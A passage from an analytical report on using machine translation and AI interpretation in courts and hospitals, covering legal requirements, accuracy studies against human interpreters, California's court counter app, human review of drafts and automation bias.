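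The department reversed course in July 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance on carrying out the English-language order. It encouraged federal agencies to consider AI and machine translation as cheaper ways to communicate with people who have limited English, and to cut back on nonessential multilingual services. NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) argues that civil rights protections remain in force. It is right on the law, because neither the order nor Bondi's memorandum can repeal Title VI.

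The change still affects courts more than hospitals. A regulation requires hospitals to have important machine translations reviewed, and the department that wrote it would have to go through a formal process to remove the regulation. For state courts, human review was only federal guidance, so the Justice Department could withdraw its support with a memorandum. The National Center had relied on the older guidance in its advice only two months earlier. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which published a report on language access in May 2026, can investigate and recommend but can't restore the old position.

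Rule 604 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is a firmer obstacle to software in federal trial courts. It requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear or affirm that the translation will be true, which, as in Ohio, assumes that the interpreter is a person.

The Court Interpreters Act doesn't cover immigration courts, but their own regulations have similar wording. Under 8 CFR 1003.22, "any person" acting as an interpreter at a hearing must be sworn, except government employees. Under 8 CFR 1003.33, a document in another language must come with an English translation and a certificate in which the translator attests to their competence and the translation's accuracy. An asylum seeker can presumably use software to draft a translation of a birth certificate or police report, but a competent person must still sign the certificate.

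Neither regulation expressly forbids machine interpretation, because their drafters weren't thinking about it. The oath and the certificate do at least identify a person. The Justice Department runs the immigration courts and can amend their regulations itself, so these protections are easier to change than a statute would be. They also depend on the signer's care. A relative who speaks some English can certify a machine's output without reading it closely, and the judge will see a properly completed form.

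### Bills that would settle the question

California's legislature considered adding a requirement for human involvement to its laws on health care and public services. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 843, a bill on language access in health coverage, in 2025. AB 1242, which dealt mainly with state agencies, would have required them to assess the language needs of everyone eligible for their services, not only current users, and created a Language Access Director in the state's health and human services agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025). A committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, which ended its chances for the session.

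AB 1242 addressed machines only in its definitions, which would have excluded AI without human review from the terms "qualified interpreter", "qualified translator" and "translation", according to Nguyen. This works well for documents, but for speech it leaves open whether AI with human review could count as a qualified interpreter, and what the reviewer would have to do during a conversation. A later bill could avoid the problem by defining an interpreter as a person.

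California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on some AI-generated patient communications, but a provider can omit it if a human has reviewed the message. Texas requires providers to disclose the use of AI in health care. Neither law guarantees the patient an interpreter.

Representative Grace Meng introduced the Language Access for All Act in Congress on January 22, 2026. Heldenberg (2026), in *Language Access for All Act of 2026*, describes it as enforceable, but it is only a bill. Heldenberg's company sells AI medical interpretation, and his article recommends its product for the job. He says the bill would require federal agencies to write language access plans, have a qualified human verify every AI-generated translation, and audit their AI systems for accuracy every two years. The Justice Department would run a complaint system, and noncompliance would count as discrimination.

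Verifying every translation goes well beyond the health care rule, which doesn't require checks on unimportant text. It would probably be wasteful for a notice about parking, and an agency with too few translators might respond by translating less. The audits are a better idea, since they could find a tool that keeps making the same mistake in Farsi, which reviewers could miss if each sees only one document. The bill is aimed at federal agencies, so it would affect hospitals and state courts mostly through the agencies that fund them. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

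## How accurate machines are beside trained interpreters

Ohio banned AI interpretation in court, while Wisconsin's sponsors wanted it in place of interpreters. Whether either was right depends partly on how the software's errors compare with those of the person who would otherwise interpret. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that software comes close to professionals in Spanish, at least with written text, but does much worse in several other languages. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine.

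### What counts as an error

Researchers usually sort errors by type. An omission leaves out something the speaker said, an addition puts in something nobody said, and a substitution replaces one meaning with another. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, give examples from hospital discharge instructions. One translation omitted a line telling patients who felt unwell to take their rescue medication. Another substituted "poetry" for "sensation", warning of "changes in poetry" after surgery.

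An error's type doesn't determine how serious it is. Translating "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" probably did no harm, but translating a nasogastric feeding tube as a "test tube" could have hurt the patient. Martos and colleagues therefore had raters score severity from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect on care). They treated scores of 1 to 3 as clinically important, which includes errors that would only delay care.

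Counting all errors and counting harmful ones can give quite different results. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, compared the app with trained interpreters on 84 passages of doctors' speech. They rated 28 of the app's passages linguistically wrong, compared with 17 of the interpreters'. A clinician then looked for mistakes that mattered medically and found 28 in the app's passages but only 4 in the interpreters'. The app was about 1.6 times as bad on the first count and seven times as bad on the second. (Its two totals match by chance. The linguistic count apparently leaves out passages that the researchers rated only partly wrong.)

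Total error counts can also mix accuracy with style. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) found that the most senior translators made less than half as many fluency errors as the most junior ones but weren't consistently more accurate. A court that chose translators by total errors would mostly be selecting for fluency.

High accuracy per sentence can still leave errors in many documents. Kong and colleagues (2025), summarized in the review *Beyond translation*, tested GPT-4 and Google Translate on discharge instructions. In Spanish and Chinese, more than 90% of sentences had no error that could affect the patient's understanding. But if each sentence has a 10% chance of such an error, independently of the others, a 20-sentence document has an 88% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which would make the true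 figure lower. Most of these errors aren't dangerous. Even in Russian, where accuracy fell to about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google, no more than 6% of documents had a potentially harmful error.

### How machine interpretation works

Most systems that interpret speech run three programs in a row, as Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, explains. Speech recognition turns what someone said into text, translation software turns that text into the other language, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Each step has its own weaknesses:

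- Speech recognition struggles with background noise, accents and unfinished sentences.
- Translation struggles with ambiguous words and with anything that depends on context. Spanish often drops the subject of a sentence, so software has to guess whether "he", "she" or "you" did something.
- The synthetic voice can sound flat or pause in the wrong place, which may change the emphasis even when every word is right.

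Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If speech recognition writes down the wrong word, the translation can be wrong even if the translation step works correctly. A human interpreter who hears something odd can ask the speaker to repeat it, but a simple chain of programs continues without asking.

A single model can also translate speech directly into speech in the other language. It could then use the speaker's tone, which a transcript drops. But it may leave no transcript, in which case someone investigating an error couldn't tell whether the model misrecognized the speaker's words or mistranslated them.

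### Written translation

Martos and colleagues used 34 discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to patients, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated all of them into four languages. Other professional translators then rated the translations without knowing whether a person or the machine had produced them. The table shows how many sections and whole documents had at least one clinically important error.

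| Language | Sections: machine | Sections: professional | Documents: machine | Documents: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the software and the professionals did equally well on individual sections. The difference on whole documents, eight against four, could easily be due to chance. In Somali, nearly every section of the machine translation had an important error, and no hospital should give a family such a translation unchecked.

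More than half of the professionals' Chinese translations had an error that raters thought could at least delay care. Only one rater scored each section, so a strict rater in Chinese would have raised the error rates for both the software and the professionals. Even so, a fair test of the software can't assume that professional translations are perfect.

Azure AI Translator is an older kind of software, built only for translation. The hospital's technical staff preferred it to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, because they worried that a language model would make things up. The study therefore doesn't show how well current language models would do, and some evidence suggests that they have narrowed the gap in accuracy between languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that language models kept the meaning of patient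 education materials about as well in Tagalog and Haitian Creole as in Spanish.

Those materials were standardized, though, and real discharge instructions are often harder to translate because busy staff write them with typos and abbreviations. The finding also compares languages with one another, so it doesn't show how the models would do beside a professional. *Labadain-MedQA*, a November 2026 paper on Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste, compared human and language-model translations of medical texts. Two health professionals rated both highly, but rated the human translations significantly better.

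Legal documents from government agencies are closer to what a court would need. Twenty-seven professional translators took part in an English-to-Spanish test of such documents, published in July 2026. GPT-4 scored higher overall than DeepL and Google Translate. Correcting a machine draft took less time than translating from scratch, and the translations were about as good. This is a good reason to doubt the part of Ohio's ban that stops courts from using software for first drafts. It isn't evidence that an uncorrected draft is good enough, and the quality of a corrected draft depends on the professional noticing the errors.

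Machine translation has improved so fast that older results are mainly of historical interest. In early studies, according to Haynes, software turned "take with food" into "eat it as food". In 2024, GPT-4 still made about twice as many major errors as senior translators in the *Benchmarking* comparison. By January 2026, reviewers in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found Claude Sonnet's Spanish clinically acceptable and flagged only one case, over regional vocabulary. However, that pilot did not include human translations for comparison.

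### Live speech

*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of a machine against certified interpreters. The researchers' university in Houston built LingualAI, an English–Spanish interpreting app. Actors recorded three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, 33 lines in all, and the app and two certified medical interpreters each interpreted them. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recorded interpretations from 1 to 5 without being told which came from the app, though they could probably recognize it by its synthetic voice.

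The researchers decided in advance to treat the app as no worse in practice if it scored within 0.30 points of the interpreters. The app met that standard for terminology (4.75 against the interpreters' 4.81) and for meaning (4.70 against 4.82). It fell well short on clarity, and the widest gap was in fluency (3.72 against 4.86). Most of the problems the researchers noticed were in how the app spoke, such as a misplaced pause in a question about a nasal rinse.

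This result is encouraging for Spanish but limited. With a stricter margin of 0.20, only terminology still passed. The raters often disagreed, and not all of them finished the later scenarios. Average scores can also hide a single dangerous mistranslation, and the study reported no count of harmful errors. The actors spoke from scripts in good recording conditions, while a real patient may mumble or change her mind halfway through a sentence.

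The app took an average of 9.7 seconds to deliver each message. Singh and colleagues consider that short enough for a normal conversation, but it seems long. A hearing with 100 messages would include about 16 minutes of waiting. The app's appeal is its low price. A ten-minute conversation costs 3 or 4 cents to run, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video.

Feinberg and colleagues had Google Translate and one trained interpreter for each of six languages interpret 14 passages from recorded clinic visits, including the "ums" and half-finished sentences. Professionals translated the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know whether the machine or an interpreter had produced them judged which errors were clinically significant. The table shows how many of the 14 passages had such an error.

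| Language | Google Translate | Trained interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |

One error reversed the meaning of a medication instruction. The doctor said to do something every morning "even if you don't have a headache", but the interpretation was "if you don't have a headache every morning".

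The app got a third of the passages clinically wrong, compared with about 5% for the interpreters. The app may have had an advantage, because a researcher read the passages aloud to it, while the interpreters worked from the original clinic recordings. None of the interpreters had national certification, and each had taken only a four-week course, but they were more accurate than the app in most of the languages.

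Amharic was the exception. The interpreter and the app made nearly the same number of clinically significant errors, and the interpreter made more linguistic errors, nine against six. This shows that the ranking depends on the individual interpreter as well as the language, but 14 passages and one interpreter are too few to show that software matches Amharic interpreters in general. A hospital that can find only a weak interpreter may do little better than it would with an app.

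Published tests comparing live machine interpretation with certified interpreters in court are hard to find. The results from clinics probably overstate how well the software would work there, because a defendant needs simultaneous interpretation, and an app that waits for someone to finish and then takes ten seconds can't provide it.

### California's translation app

California's courts used machine interpretation only outside the courtroom for several years, and some of the conversations have since become public. In 2017 a state commission judged the technology not yet accurate enough for hearings or trials but recommended trying it at service counters. A working group of judges, interpreters and technical staff then tested products from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020). The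 group used scripts of typical conversations in English and Spanish and scored accuracy from 0 to 5. It chose not to apply courtroom standards because service counters had no established standard.

The CA Courts Translator launched in July 2021, according to slides in California Courts' *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025). It covered more than 130 languages and dialects, using a customized Google model for Spanish and ordinary Google Translate for the rest. According to the slides, 28 courts have access, while CRLA and its allies count at least 32 and say the program began in about 2020.

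The advocates obtained transcripts through public records requests and had qualified translators redo some of them. In one exchange, a Spanish speaker wanted the final paperwork from a DUI (driving under the influence) charge. The speaker apparently said the English letters, and the app transcribed them as "DIU hay". DIU is the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device, and "hay" sounds like the English letter I. The app then correctly translated DIU as IUD, so the clerk read that this person had an IUD and a lawyer who was "asking for an end to the paperwork".

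The clerk asked what paperwork the speaker meant and whether the case was new or old. The speaker tried again, explaining that the document would prove payment and help with getting legal papers to work. The app produced "IUD" a second time and left out the reference to immigration. The clerk, apparently looking for a new court case, said the court had none for this person.

An interpreter would have heard "DUI" and known what it meant, but neither the clerk nor the speaker had a good way to see the app's mistake. The clerk had a readable English sentence and no Spanish to check it against. The speaker got back reasonable questions about paperwork, which didn't reveal that the app had misheard the most important word. A clerk might have wondered why someone was mentioning a contraceptive at a court counter, but would have had trouble guessing that the person meant drunk driving.

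Other errors were easier to spot. When someone typed "diguay", a phonetic spelling of DUI, the app left the word untranslated. The clerk carried on and offered more time to produce a driver's license, although the person had just said they couldn't get one for three months. In another exchange, the app mistranscribed a clerk's English, so someone facing a $700 fine received the instruction to "sting the judge to reduce a fever". The clerk had probably said something about asking the judge to reduce a fee, and could have caught the error by reading the English transcript.

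The app also translated a Punjabi speaker's statement that they did not have much money as "I have so much money", an especially serious error at a counter where people ask for lower fines. It translated a plea of "no contest" into Spanish as meaning there was no competition.

The advocates chose these examples, like the others in their letter, and give no error rate. Their translators also had time to think, which live interpreters don't have. The transcripts are still good evidence that the app made serious errors in ordinary use. A random sample from each language, scored by people who didn't know its purpose, would show how often the app made such errors. The Judicial Council could run that test if it still has the records.

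The council's side appears mainly in the 2025 slides, which its consultants at the National Center for State Courts prepared. The slides describe the app as a tool for short, simple exchanges when no other language help is reasonably available. Staff in focus groups at five courts agreed that it worked well for such exchanges and valued being able to help people when no bilingual colleague was there. They also reported connection problems and confused users. The slides list legal terms, longer messages and transcribing what the public said among the app's weaknesses, which matches the advocates' examples quite closely.

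This evidence is mostly the opinion of staff, who usually couldn't tell whether a translation was right. An expert reviewed the app's Spanish messages to help improve it, but the review didn't help people who had already left the counter. According to the advocates, no expert reviewed the messages in other languages.

The app's service ended on April 24, 2026, according to a California Courts notice that gives no reason. The Judicial Council of California has since asked vendors to propose a "next-generation voice translator" for courts across the state, so the question of accuracy will come up again with newer software.

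### When the alternative is an untrained person or nobody

Courts and clinics often have to choose between an app and a relative to interpret, but none of these studies compares the two on the same material. Nápoles and colleagues' figures for untrained interpreters can't be compared directly with Feinberg's, because the two studies used different passages and scoring.

For Spanish, good software probably beats an untrained relative at conveying a short, clear message. Such software came close to certified interpreters on meaning in Singh's scripted visits, and untrained people made about twice as many errors as professionals in the Nápoles study. For Burmese or Swahili speech, Google Translate made so many serious errors that an adult who speaks both languages well may be the safer choice. A relative can ask what someone meant, but may also have reasons to change the message.

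An app is better than nothing for finding the right window or a hearing time. Patients often find even imperfect machine interpretation reassuring, according to *Beyond translation*, but reassurance can be a problem when the interpretation is wrong. Without an app, two people with no common language know they haven't understood each other, and one of them may look for help, but the clerk in the DUI exchange had an answer that looked usable. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on voice translation in which health professionals thought they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

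The comparison matters most for languages in which certified interpreters are scarcest. In California's courts, these include Punjabi and Mixteco, and none of these studies tested either one.

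## What human reviewers of machine translation catch and miss

The federal health care rule relies on a qualified translator to catch machine translation errors in important documents, and Spulak advises courts to treat machine translation as a draft for a professional to correct. Neither specifies how long the translator should spend on a page or how many errors a competent one should find. Professionals who know both languages can turn a poor draft into a good translation, but they need more time than a busy court may want to pay for. Physicians who can't read the translation miss some dangerous errors.

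### Orange County's procedure

The Superior Court in Orange County, California, built its own translation system because commercial tools often got court terms wrong, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts*. The system, called the Court Application for Translation (CAT), handles Spanish and Vietnamese. Accounts by Runyon (2025), in *AI in court translation*, and in NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* describe roughly this procedure:

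1. Staff train the software on the Judicial Council's legal glossaries and on the court's existing Spanish and Vietnamese forms.
2. The software drafts a translation on the court's own system, behind a firewall.
3. Certified translators and interpreters who have signed confidentiality agreements review the draft, score it and identify errors.
4. Staff track the errors and use the reviewers' comments to adjust the software.
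5. The court adds a disclaimer telling readers that it used AI.

The court started with brochures, video scripts and other educational material. Between October 2024 and April 2025, reviewers checked 113 sections:

| Language | No changes needed | Minor corrections | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 57% | 39% | 4% |

About four sections in all had major errors, so the gap between 3% and 4% means very little. These figures also cover only the errors that reviewers found. To learn how many they missed, the court would need a second reviewer to check the same sections without seeing the first reviewer's corrections.

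The figures apparently come from a version built on Microsoft's Azure translator. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)*, a presentation by two of the court's senior managers (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), reports that the court later compared that version with a large language model. In a blind comparison, a certified translator gave the language model's Spanish an average of 3.75 out of 5 and Azure's 2.80. But the scale ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural", so it mostly measured how well the Spanish read. A fluent sentence with the wrong hearing date could have scored 5. In a separate check, a language model compared 400 items with the Judicial Council's official translations, and the gap was smaller, 3.85 against 3.58.

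The next documents, reports in juvenile dependency cases, were much harder. In these cases, a court decides whether to take a child from parents accused of abuse or neglect. The reports often run past 75 pages, and an interpreter used to spend three or four hours reading one aloud in the parent's language. The court planned to try the software in mid-September 2025 in one courtroom, on one type of report. But after what Sanchez and Howard call an "interpreter crisis", the court introduced it on August 21 in every dependency courtroom, for all reports.

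Sanchez and Howard mention quality checks while the court was developing this use, but no step in which a translator corrects each report before a parent receives it. If there is no such step, the court has tested its software but does not review the individual translations. Testing a sample can show how often the software makes mistakes, but someone has to read a parent's report to find the mistakes in it.

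The court's deputy chief operations officer, Blanca Escobedo, said in a webinar that CAT had reduced spending on translation and produced documents much faster. Runyon reports no figure for either, and NCSC lists cost savings without an amount, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from faster drafting and how much from less checking.

### Professionals correcting a draft

In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested whether correcting a machine draft, known as post-editing, works as well as translating from scratch. They had ChatGPT-4o translate 20 discharge instructions, written by physicians at a children's hospital and averaging 75 words, into six languages. Professional linguists corrected the drafts, and other linguists from the same company translated the English without a draft. Then 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers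 rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Language | Minutes to translate from scratch | Minutes to correct the draft | Overall quality of the corrected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 | Similar |
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 | Better |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 | Better |
| Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 | Similar |
| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 | Similar |
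| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 | Better |

Correcting a machine translation took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch, and the raters preferred the corrected version more often (46.5% to 28.4%). This is good evidence that human review can work. In the July 2026 test of legal documents in Spanish, correcting a draft was also faster, and the conclusion about quality was similar.

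ChatGPT's own translations were worst in Armenian and Somali. Reviewing the Armenian drafts took almost as long as a colleague's translation from scratch, and it raised the average rating from 2.4 to 3.9, above the 3.6 for the colleague's version. Each Somali draft got less than four minutes of review. The reviewed Somali versions were about as good overall as the translation done from scratch, but the linguists among the raters found that they lost more information and read less well.

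One explanation is that the Somali reviewers worked too quickly and left in phrases that a translator starting from the English would never have chosen. The experiment can't confirm this, because different people worked on each language, and Brewster and colleagues rated the translations without counting the errors the reviewers removed. A hospital should still be suspicious when reviewers work quickly through drafts in a language that the software handles badly.

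The raters agreed with one another only moderately in most languages. The texts were also very short, and a reviewer who stays alert for 75 words may lose focus over a 75-page document.

### Reviewers who can't read the translation

A physician may have to decide whether to give a patient a machine translation without knowing the language. The American Translators Association, which Spulak quotes, warns that such a person "will never know if it guessed correctly". Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested how much two simple aids could help.

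Researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. About three in ten used Google Translate at least monthly when writing discharge instructions. Each physician saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the translations inadequate and nine of them a moderate to life-threatening risk. The researchers had chosen difficult sentences, so these error rates aren't typical.

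The physicians first made their decisions without help, then saw the same sentences again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality label from a separate program that rated how much of the meaning the translation kept. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google Translate turned its own Chinese output back into English.

| Sentence about | Risk from the bad translation | Rejected it with a quality label | Rejected it with a back-translation |
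|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting | Moderate | 23% | 80% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
| Painkillers and driving | Moderate | 43% | 71% |
| Draining a knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Two antibiotics | High | 53% | 94% |
| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |

Across these six sentences, physicians with back-translations rejected the bad translation 87% of the time on average, compared with 46% for those with quality labels. But back-translation is far from reliable, because translating the text back can introduce new errors or hide an error by happening to reverse it. Only 31% of physicians with back-translations caught a mildly risky error in a sentence about which painkillers to avoid.

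The quality labels improved physicians' overall decisions more than back-translations did. On a score that rewards confident right answers and penalizes confident wrong ones, with a maximum of 100, physicians rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations. The labels mainly helped physicians recognize good translations, while back-translations helped them recognize bad ones. Back-translations may have helped with bad ones partly because their English often looks odd, which makes people suspicious of every translation. Rejecting every translation would catch every error but leave patients without translations.

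### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence, or a little checking, would show it is wrong. It can lead a person to act on a wrong answer or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study seem to have both trusted wrong quality labels and ignored a correct one. The program labeled the two high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning, and many physicians then approved them. It correctly labeled the translation of the epilepsy sentence as missing significant parts of the meaning, but one in five physicians would still have given it to the patient. Physicians said they would be more confident using the quality labels at work than back-translation (2.6 out of 5 against 1.6), even though the labels let more of the dangerous errors through.

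Knowing the language reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it. A translator who starts from the English has to decide what each phrase means, while one who starts from a draft can accept a smooth sentence without making that decision. Better software could make this worse, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty documents has less reason to look hard at the next.

### How many errors reach the reader

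Suppose a court uses software to translate 1,000 documents a year. Each has ten pages of 250 words, which the software translates in 50 short sections. The rate of major errors in Orange County's Vietnamese drafts was 4%. If 4% of the court's sections contain one serious error, each document has two on average, or 2,000 a year across all documents.

Brewster's linguists took 7.1 minutes to correct 75 words, or about 24 minutes for a 250-word page. If a reviewer working at that speed catches 90% of serious errors, 200 a year still reach readers.

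To estimate how many errors a faster reviewer would miss, we can make the simplest assumption, which is that the reviewer has the same chance of noticing any remaining error in every minute spent on a page. If a reviewer misses 10% of the errors in 24 minutes, then a reviewer who spends *t* minutes misses a share of 0.1^(*t*/24).

| Minutes per page | Reviewer hours per year | Share of errors caught | Serious errors reaching readers |
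|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4,000 | 90% | 200 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 68% | about 630 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 44% | about 1,120 |
| 3 | 500 | 25% | about 1,500 |

Cutting review time by seven-eighths saves the work of nearly two full-time employees but lets through more than seven times as many errors. If every document started with two errors, about 19% would still contain at least one after the slow review, and about 94% after the fast one. Every document would carry the same assurance that a qualified translator had reviewed it.

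The 90% and the shape of the curve are guesses, and a good translator may well read faster without missing much. A court could replace them with its own measurements by adding known errors to some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find at different speeds. It would have to remove any errors they missed before anybody used the documents.

The calculation also leaves out automation bias. Suppose a quarter of the errors are in sentences so plausible that the reviewer accepts them no matter how long the review takes. Then the 24-minute review catches 67.5% of all errors, and 650 reach readers instead of 200. More time won't catch those errors, but a second reviewer might, and so might a rule that the translator must translate key items such as dates and doses before seeing the draft.

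At 24 minutes a page, a 75-page dependency report would take 30 hours to correct. Even at twice that speed it would take about two working days, while an interpreter could read the report aloud in half a day. A court that turned to software because it was short of interpreters will be tempted to skip the correction.

### Why live speech is harder to review

Brewster's linguists needed about seven minutes to correct 75 words, which a person can say in about half a minute. A reviewer working at that pace can't correct speech before the listener hears it, so the review has to come afterward.

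Checking the transcript later can improve the software for future users, but it can miss errors that happened before the translation step. CRLA and its allies obtained exchanges from California court counters, including one in which a clerk's deadline for producing a driver's license appeared in the app as "by 1:17 this date". The Spanish version treated 1:17 as a time of day. A translator comparing the two texts would find the Spanish faithful to the English, and only someone who knew which date the clerk meant could find the error.

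In October 2026 the Judicial Council canceled the state's plan to bring newer software to court counters, saying the service needed a review of its accuracy and efficiency, according to Sleap (2026), in *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault*. San Diego's court had used the earlier app about once a month in its civil office. Staff reported that it had trouble with people who spoke quickly, and they preferred a telephone service that connects callers to a person.

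### Interpreters who read from a screen

Requiring a human interpreter doesn't guarantee that the human does the interpreting. *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (rpstranslations, 2026), a blog post by a working interpreter, describes two events where people hired as conference interpreters read AI translations aloud from their laptops. Colleagues in other booths noticed long delays, repeated mistakes with names and places, and cultural references that made no sense. When confronted, the hired interpreters reportedly admitted it and boasted that the software let them sound like native speakers of two languages.

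The blogger heard about these incidents from colleagues, and two events aren't enough to tell how common the practice is. But the blogger makes a good point that somebody who relies on the software because they can't follow the speaker also can't tell when the software is wrong. An audience would have even less reason to doubt a confident human voice than a synthetic one.

Interpreters who read out a machine translation would be harder to detect in court than at a conference. Conference interpreters work near colleagues who know the languages, while a court interpreter may be the only person in the room who does. An interpreter working by video could have the software on a second screen that nobody else sees. Certification would not help much either. The examination measures what candidates can do without the software, so a passing score is little guide to the accuracy of a translation they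 only read out.

Companies also sell on-screen aids openly. According to *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026), Intercall shows interpreters a live transcript and translation in both languages, and more than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use it. The article is promotional, but its argument is plausible. Research on the "tightrope hypothesis" suggests that interpreters work close to the limit of their mental capacity and become less accurate when the load rises. A screen showing a long number or an unfamiliar drug name leaves the interpreter less to remember.

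The same hypothesis also gives a reason to worry, because reading the screen is another task, and an interpreter near the limit has little attention left for doubting the text. A fair test would give interpreters the same recorded hearing with and without the screen, and put some wrong names and numbers on it. If they repeat most of the wrong ones, the aid has unintentionally led them to read from the screen instead of interpreting what they hear.

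A court could reasonably let interpreters use software to prepare a glossary but forbid them to read its translation aloud. Using a live transcript falls somewhere in between. The blogger objected to an interpreter who had promised consecutive interpretation but instead translated from a transcript of the speech. That seems less serious than reading out a machine translation, because the interpreter still did the translating, though any mistake in the transcript would have carried over into the translation.

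### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. The evidence, Green argues, suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and don't reliably tell which is which. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person in charge of it, and the public feels safer than it should.

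Time pressure makes the first problem worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public gets a say on whether to adopt the algorithm. He doesn't want agencies simply to remove the human.

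A translator's best reply is that a translation is unusually checkable because she has the English in front of her. A judge looking at a prediction that a defendant will miss court has nothing to compare it with. Brewster's linguists did improve the drafts, and by a lot in Armenian, so the claim that people lack the ability is too strong for qualified translators with enough time, though it fits Mehandru's physicians much better.

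This reply supports the health care rule, which requires a qualified translator, more than it supports a policy that only requires a human in the loop. It also supplies the kind of evidence that Green wants an agency to have before it starts. But the rule doesn't require a hospital to show that its own translators, working at its own pace, catch any errors.

A second reply is that even poor review is better than nothing. In the example above, review at six minutes a page still stops 44% of serious errors, and Brewster and colleagues note that hospitals often provide discharge instructions only in English. The argument is strong for a family that would otherwise get no translation, but weaker where the machine replaces a person. Parents in Orange County used to have an interpreter read the report to them, and some of them would now get a translation that perhaps nobody had corrected. They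 do gain a copy to keep and reread, which has some value when the report is 75 pages long.

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) raises an objection about the reviewer. It examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the press covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human takes the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organization of ethnographers, summarizes the idea. This can happen by accident or by design.

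A certified translator who gets three minutes to review each page is likely to be blamed for errors she had little chance to catch. If a parent misses a hearing because of a wrong date, her name is on the review. The manager who set the pace and the company that supplied the software are much less visibly connected to the mistake, although either could have prevented more errors than she could.

Professionals routinely answer for work they didn't draft, which gives them a reason to be careful. It is fair to blame a law partner for a made-up citation in a brief that an associate wrote, because the partner controls the schedule and could have checked the citation, sent the brief back or refused to sign it. A translator is in a similar position if she can reject a bad draft and take the time to redo it. But if she must finish 80 pages by five o'clock, she doesn't have that control, and blaming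 her would not slow down the next batch.

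## How errors in court are found and who answers for them

Court interpreters seldom take the blame for other people's failures. When an interpreter makes a mistake, the defendant or litigant who needed her is the most likely to suffer. That person usually has to catch the mistake during the hearing, despite not speaking the court's language, because appeal courts are reluctant to consider mistakes raised later.

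### Who could notice

In the San Francisco assault case, the judge happened to know Chinese and noticed that the interpreter had left out the stabbing. Nobody else was well placed to catch it. The witness needed an interpreter, so he was unlikely to catch a mistake in the English. Jurors would have heard only the English, and judges usually tell bilingual jurors to go by the interpreter's version. The prosecutor might have wondered why the answer didn't match the police report. The teenager's lawyer, even if she spoke Chinese, had no reason to complain, because the error helped her client.

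Another interpreter in the room is most likely to notice an error, as happened in *United States v. Huang* (2d Cir. 1992). Four men were on trial in New York for kidnapping Chen Han Ying, who testified in Mandarin through an interpreter approved by the federal court's interpreters office. Late in Chen's cross-examination, the prosecution brought in a substitute, Arthur Kwok, who had worked in the state courts for about three years. He didn't have the federal office's approval, and the prosecutors hadn't checked whether he did.

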